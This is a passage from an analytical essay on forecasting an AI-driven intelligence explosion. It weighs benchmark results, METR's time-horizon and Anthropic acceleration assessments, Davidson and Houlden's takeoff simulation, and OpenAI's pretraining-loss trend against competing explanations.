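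They recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each problem, and compared every model with the best human attempt at that problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these best attempts (95% confidence range 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much time on the chip to reach the same score. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

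For a company with a fixed stock of chips, using experiments 2.3 times as efficiently is like having chips that run 2.3 times as fast. A single gain of this size would make research faster but wouldn't keep it accelerating, so the trend is more important than the level. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

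Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when superintelligent AI will arrive. The probability that better choice of experiments would be enough for a singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the rate they measured on small problems also applies to research at the leading companies.

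The models' final scores have improved much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026 with no sign of acceleration. The efficiency measure compares how soon two attempts reach the weaker one's final score, so a model can become far more efficient by matching a human result sooner, without going much beyond it. An intelligence explosion would need AIs doing research to keep finding improvements that people haven't found.

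There is little sign of real invention in the models' solutions. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of them by originality. Most adjusted or combined known methods, some changed a known method, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for real invention.

The benchmark also includes some direct evidence on whether thinking can replace compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, it used the chip about 1.4 times as efficiently. It began to predict the result of each experiment and to set conditions for stopping early, much as Davidson suggested abundant AI researchers would. But the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes 1, so the extra thinking may have had no effect on efficiency.

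Several features of the benchmark probably make the models look better than they are. The problems come with a quick, reliable way to score solutions, which researchers at the frontier often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts were also more careful to rule out chance. The strongest of them measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while one of the best models rarely repeated an experiment.

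*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tests the choice of research problem, which TasteVal doesn't. It asked AI models to propose research using only literature available in 2025, and compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models often picked the same broad directions as the researchers, but their concrete approaches were much less similar. This is weaker evidence than a test with real results, because a proposal can differ from what people did and still be good.

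A benchmark on a single chip also cannot show whether small experiments predict large ones, and it does not affect Josephson's objection. But it makes one part of Davidson's case more credible, because AI systems now seem to choose small experiments at least as well as experts do.

### How much progress might fit into a year

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden simulate a software intelligence explosion. The simulation begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume that the stock of chips stays fixed from then on, that σ is 1, and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

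The estimate of r starts from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers, and is then adjusted several times.

| Reason for adjusting | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run add to progress | 4 |
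| Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines, for which there are easy new discoveries | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

This r already includes the effect of fixed chips, so it only has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate. Several of the adjustments are guesses, and some are larger than the difference between the final estimate and 1, so Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They also assume that labour contributes half of research effort. If it contributed a third, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, and nothing else in Davidson and Houlden's equations changed, the central value would fall from 1.2 to 0.8 and progress would slow from the start.

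In the simulation, r falls further as software improves and reaches zero when software can't become any more efficient. Davidson and Houlden put that limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first fully automated research system. They reach these figures by comparing AI training with human learning and then estimating how much better than a human brain a learning system could be. They call the location of the limit a massive remaining uncertainty.

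Davidson and Houlden's headline result depends less on r than it might seem, because the arrival of so many AI researchers suddenly speeds up software progress before any feedback takes effect. They assume that software has provided about half of recent AI progress and chips the other half, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. To fit that into one year, software has to improve six times as fast as before, on average. From surveys of AI researchers and simple models, they estimate that the initial jump in speed is between twofold and 32-fold, with a median of eightfold.

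If the pace then stayed constant for the year, their range would give a 60% chance of more than three years of progress and a 17% chance of more than ten. The full simulation gives almost the same results, 57% and 18%. The match is partly luck, because some simulated runs speed up while others slow down, but it shows that the forecast mostly reflects the initial jump. Someone who thinks r is slightly below 1 could accept most of the 60%, while someone who expects compute to limit the initial jump to three- or fourfold should reject it even if r is above 1.

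Three years of progress is a lot, since it took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, and another three to reach the reasoning model o3. A takeoff at this speed would be moderate by Bostrom's definition. Forethought's simulation would need far more extreme assumptions to produce a fast takeoff, which lasts days at most. Even 30 years of progress in one year would require either a new approach to AI or room for efficiency to improve by 30 orders of magnitude.

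### Explosive growth without a software explosion

Ege Erdil's work with Tamay Besiroglu predicts economic growth of more than 30% a year after widespread automation, but Erdil is much more sceptical about software. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, put the chance of the software-only route at over 50%.

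Erdil's reason is that the evidence doesn't justify high confidence in a feedback loop that continues for many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil is also doubting an extreme event, something like ten years of progress in six months. Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance of ten years of progress in one year, and their figure assumes that AI has already automated all AI research. Erdil's estimate covers only the next three years, so it also has to allow for the chance that automation takes longer. Erdil may therefore be no more sceptical than they are about the software explosion itself.

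In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil expected AI to be able to do every remote job by around 2045. Besiroglu, who expected it somewhat sooner, compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", when changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities mattered as well as engines. He also pointed out that major new abilities, such as mastering complex games or using language, had arrived about once every three years, while training compute grew about a thousandfold each time. He thought training compute could grow by only another three or four orders of magnitude before AI took up a sizeable share of the world economy.

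In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, both still expected the economy to double every year or two eventually. The two views are compatible because a growing economy can build more chip factories and power stations, whereas a software explosion is limited to the chips it has. A shortage of experiment compute slows the feedback loop to the speed at which people and machines can build things, but the loop can still accelerate.

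## What recent measurements of AI progress imply under each method

By late 2026, AI developers had begun to publish figures on how quickly their models were improving, and outside researchers had examined one company's internal records. These data measure some of the quantities in this dispute, but they have narrowed it less than one might hope. Forecasters who accept the same measurements still disagree about what comes next, whichever method they use.

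### Time horizons and the shape of the curve

METR measures an AI system's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour on tasks that mostly involve software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

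A forecaster extending this trend has to decide whether doublings will keep taking 3.6 months. The following arithmetic is not METR's. At a constant pace, the horizon doubles ten times in 36 months, growing from 27 hours to 27,648 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. If instead the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 3.6/(1 − 0.9) = 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in the same period.

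| Months from now | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86 hours | 90 hours |
| 12 | 272 hours | 389 hours |
| 24 | 1.4 working years | 19 working years |
| 30 | 4.4 working years | about 1,800 working years |
| 36 | 14 working years | infinite |

A curve that reaches infinity is less absurd for time horizons than for population or output. An AI with finite abilities would have an infinite time horizon if it could do any task at least half the time, however long the task would take a person.

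The two forecasts differ by only 5% after six months and about 43% after a year. Measurements of time horizons are much less precise than that, so we could be on either curve for a year without being able to tell which. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

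Doubling times seem to have shortened already. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put them at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is about 110 days. The fall from 185 to 110 days took roughly five doublings, which is a shortening of about 10% per doubling, as in the example. But these estimates come from different sets of tasks, and one or two sudden changes of pace would produce much the same numbers as a steady shortening.

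Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier for AI than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This can't explain the recent acceleration, though, because the best systems had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

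The trend also holds up fairly well when the human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size shifts a forecast by a little over four months, which matters far less than whether the doubling time is getting shorter. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

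A one-time change in training methods could also have caused the faster stretch. In 2024 developers began to use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewards for success, to train models that reason at length before answering. At first this training used little computing power, so developers could increase that amount much faster than their total supply of chips. Once the training uses a large share of the total computing power, its share can't keep rising, and it can grow only as fast as the total does. Progress would then slow again, even without a setback.

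Epoch AI found evidence that fits this explanation. It detected an acceleration on three measures of AI ability, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. It detected no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test whose setup has not been a focus of such training. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of data on that test from before reasoning models appeared, too little to detect a change reliably.

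Some of METR's newest tasks require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence that AI could handle a 27-hour task like choosing a new direction for research.

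### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Time horizons show how quickly AI is improving, but not whether AI is causing the improvement. METR investigated that question at Anthropic, which gave it unusual access to internal data, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks from 12 August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that they neither asked for nor received access to try Anthropic's unreleased models. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of AI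 models for the work. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

The main measurement uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which also covers unreleased models. METR found that AECI scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two.

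| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

The confidence range in the first row understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR also varied its assumption about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the scores about equally well.

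METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The baseline also matters, because if Anthropic happened to progress slowly before late 2025, a return to its normal pace would look like an acceleration.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagree about what caused the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another thought hiring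 was probably the biggest factor.

Outsiders can't check the attribution to AI because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. I put more weight on the finding that Anthropic has sped up than on the 80%, because METR was able to publish the AECI analysis.

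Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. Its public risk report in August said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. The private version gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup and said that a speedup of more than twofold was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's mid-July models may already have crossed its early warning threshold.

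### How a doubled pace becomes superintelligence within a year

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that for the overall pace to double, AI must have made the researchers themselves much more than twice as fast.

Overall progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If each used to provide half of that progress and compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If software used to provide two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for the uncertainty in METR's estimates.

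Researchers also need experiments to improve software. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that each can partly replace the other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Research effort then rises with the square root of labour, so making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and the human workforce isn't growing any faster to compensate. Cotra therefore roughly estimates that AI now makes researchers about ten times as productive.

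In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on how much weight it gives to compute. If compute contributed two thirds of research effort instead of half, then by the same reasoning 8 to 27 times as much labour would be needed, even before allowing for discoveries becoming harder to make.

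In Cotra's naive extrapolation, the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year. A much simpler calculation than Cotra's shows why compounding matters. At a constant double pace, the next two years bring four "old years" of progress, where an old year is the amount of progress Anthropic used to make in a year. But if every two old years of progress doubles the pace again, the first two take one year, the next two take six months, and the two after that take three months, so an unlimited number would fit into two years. If one old year of progress is enough to double the pace, an unlimited number would fit into one year.

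METR's figure of 1.9 shows that Anthropic moved faster after October 2025 than before. But it uses a single average for the later period, so it can't show whether the pace was still rising at the end of that period, or which of these assumptions is right. To extrapolate compounding growth, a forecaster needs either several measurements of the pace or a causal reason to expect it to rise.

### Forecasts that moved to 2027

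The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, uses both a causal model and several simple trends. It focuses on when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all of the project's forecasters now expect this in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

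They say METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the change. If 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

| Basis of the forecast | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
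|---|---|
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up continue to rise exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do continues to rise | Late 2027 |
| AI's effect on software research continues to rise with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing experiments continues to improve at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

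The trend forecasts are only somewhat later than the causal model's. At least three of the four leave out any further speed-up from automation, yet still give dates no later than mid-2028. The project's model was too cautious until November, and the trends have since moved its forecast earlier. The usual complaint about mechanistic models of AI is the opposite, that they turn ordinary trends into explosive growth.

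The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use figures from the same company, including the staff estimates that METR considers very loose. The February date also comes from keeping only the simulations that match an observation to which the model had given a very low probability. If the model was wrong about why progress sped up, the matching simulations may be wrong about what follows. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because this implies slower growth than most simulations show when they only have to match the November figure.

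These dates are mostly about timelines. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would mean takeoff starts soon, but it could be fast or slow, depending on what happens once human researchers are no longer needed. The forecasters do expect the next stage to follow quickly, and give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be able to automate all white-collar work.

### Whether compute has started to limit the speed-up

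In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) takes the assessment as strong evidence that companies will fully automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. He divides the feedback loop into three stages.

In the first stage, more capable AI does more research work. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in ECI has brought a large increase in useful labour.

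In the second, more labour produces more research. If experiment compute were a strict bottleneck, the extra labour would have made little difference, because compute hasn't been growing faster than before. Davidson concludes that the roughly twofold speed-up rules out the strong bottleneck views that some economists hold. A later bottleneck, which he always considered more plausible, remains possible.

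The two-input formula supports both of his points. With equal shares and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, which is too little for most of Cotra's range. At higher elasticities, METR's estimates are too rough to show whether research effort has a ceiling.

In the third stage, more research produces more capable AI. Davidson has become only slightly more optimistic about this stage. Part of the recent acceleration came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from greater effort. He points out that sceptics who accept that progress has sped up but doubt that AI caused it still have to change their minds, because they must conclude that research has been more productive than expected.

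The economist Karthik Tadepalli offers another explanation, attributing much of the gain to added experiment compute and less than half of it to AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't show whether he is right, because a company can run many more experiments without growing its largest training runs any faster. In Cotra's calculation, a threefold speed-up in software requires nine times as much labour if experiment compute stays on its old trend. If experiment compute is also three times what it would have been on that trend, the same speed-up requires only three times as much labour.

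Tadepalli's account and Davidson's therefore disagree about whether Anthropic's experiment compute has grown unusually fast. If it has, the assessment is much weaker evidence against compute bottlenecks, because nobody has yet seen what happens when labour grows but compute does not. It would also provide little evidence about the returns to research *r* with a fixed stock of chips. METR saw relevant data, but Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks.

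Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against Tadepalli's more cautious view. However, the finding covers only about the next year, and Davidson's main worry is about what happens after that.

Davidson adds that takeoff doesn't have to accelerate to be dangerous. Even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, a pace he thinks society couldn't handle.

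### One change of pace or a continuing acceleration

Trend data can also support a calmer forecast. After METR's assessment came out, nostalgebraist (2024) compared different companies' ECI scores in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The best models' scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and this was almost entirely due to OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not show the same speedup until late 2025.

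If AI assistance had added a second acceleration, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company has doubled its pace once. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's change in late 2025 was the speed-up from large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year after OpenAI's. AI agents weren't yet good enough to help much in 2024, so nobody had credited them with that year's change.

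I find this a strong objection to extrapolating a compounding acceleration from ECI alone. It is weaker against METR's attribution of the October 2026 pace to AI, which allows that other factors started the acceleration. Reasoning training could have raised the pace in 2025, and AI assistance could have kept it high after the easy gains ran out. Public scores would look the same whether or not AI assistance had contributed.

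A third possibility is that scores made a one-time jump. Anthropic introduced a larger class of model, Mythos, in 2026, and a larger model can score higher without any change in the underlying pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone would fit a single step at Mythos, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. When dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart, a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fit the scores well. On that reading, progress did accelerate, but by less, and part of the recent gain won't recur.

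The main readings of the assessment now look like this:

| Reading | Main cause of the speed-up | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's naive extrapolation | AI makes researchers about ten times as productive | Acceleration compounds, with superintelligence within a year |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI, which has sped up progress 1.7-fold | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
| Davidson | Mostly AI labour, partly easier progress | Early automation, then either acceleration or a compute bottleneck |
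| Tadepalli | Experiment compute, with AI contributing less than half | Progress continues to depend on the supply of chips |
| nostalgebraist | Reasoning training, which reached Anthropic late | Steady progress at the new pace |

Cotra's naive extrapolation and nostalgebraist's alternative both start from the trend in ECI scores. Davidson and Tadepalli reason about the inputs to research. Within each pair, the forecasts differ because the two writers assume different causes for the bend in the curve.

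### What Google and OpenAI have measured

Anthropic may not be typical. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and greater organisational investment.

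About a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview reported by The News International. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements could both be true if AI is providing the extra research effort that a steady pace requires as ideas get harder to find. I would give the October report more weight, because it included measurements and the interview was only a remark. The report is good evidence that AI can write most of a company's code without visibly speeding up the company's progress.

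The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that forecasts based on benchmarks are far too optimistic about real work. He used ECI scores to estimate the time horizons METR's method would give at an 80% success rate, and compared them with internal data that Google published with Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI published in *Research acceleration* (2026). For the same models, his estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI found on its own internal tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of 1 September, he estimated 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

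Some of this gap probably comes from the method. A horizon at 80% success can be very short for reasons that have little to do with AI's ability. If more than a fifth of the requests inside a company are impossible or too vague to carry out, no AI can succeed 80% of the time. People may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the improvement.

How fast AI time horizons grow matters more for takeoff than how long they are now. If the horizon on real tasks were always 33 times shorter than on benchmark tasks, it would lag by about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current pace. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. If that continued, the gap would keep widening, and benchmark trends would become less useful for predicting when AI can do research by itself. Four months is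 a short period to extrapolate from.

### An acceleration that scaling laws did not predict

The sharpest recent change is in *pretraining loss*. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from inside the company. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

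Standard scaling laws would have led a forecaster to expect a slowdown. They describe loss as

loss = E + k·C^(−a),

where *C* is training compute, *E* is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and *k* and *a* are positive constants. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the distance to the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year. A distance of 1.0 that shrinks by 10% a year falls by 0.1 in the first year, 0.09 in the second and 0.081 in the third, so the annual improvement gets smaller.

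In this case, reasoning from a known relationship led to a forecast of slow progress, but measured progress was fast. The scaling law may still be correct, because it describes what happens when developers train larger models in the same way. They can make faster progress by finding better methods or by increasing compute more quickly.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI did both at once after a long delay. gw points out that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, the company then had far more chips than its earlier training runs had used, and it increased the size of its runs in several quick steps. The loss would have fallen sharply without any help from AI, and it will fall more slowly once the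 company has used up its spare chips.

This is plausible, and the timing fits. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss about as much as five years at the old rate, so two years of delayed research would not explain the whole drop. But the old rate was unusually low if OpenAI was struggling with pretraining, and larger training runs could account for much of the rest. A forecaster who extends the new trend for several years has to assume that these causes will last, or that AI-driven research will replace them.

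Loss also leaves out much of what makes recent models useful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI by publishing his own company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning.

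In February 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but its models' scores on broad indices of ability, including ECI, stayed on trend. Someone who extrapolates the loss from those months will therefore forecast a sharp acceleration, while someone who extrapolates the capability scores will forecast progress at the same rate as before. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a tentative explanation from METR that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of reasoning. A model could then be much better at predicting text but gain less from thinking for longer, which would leave its overall score on trend.
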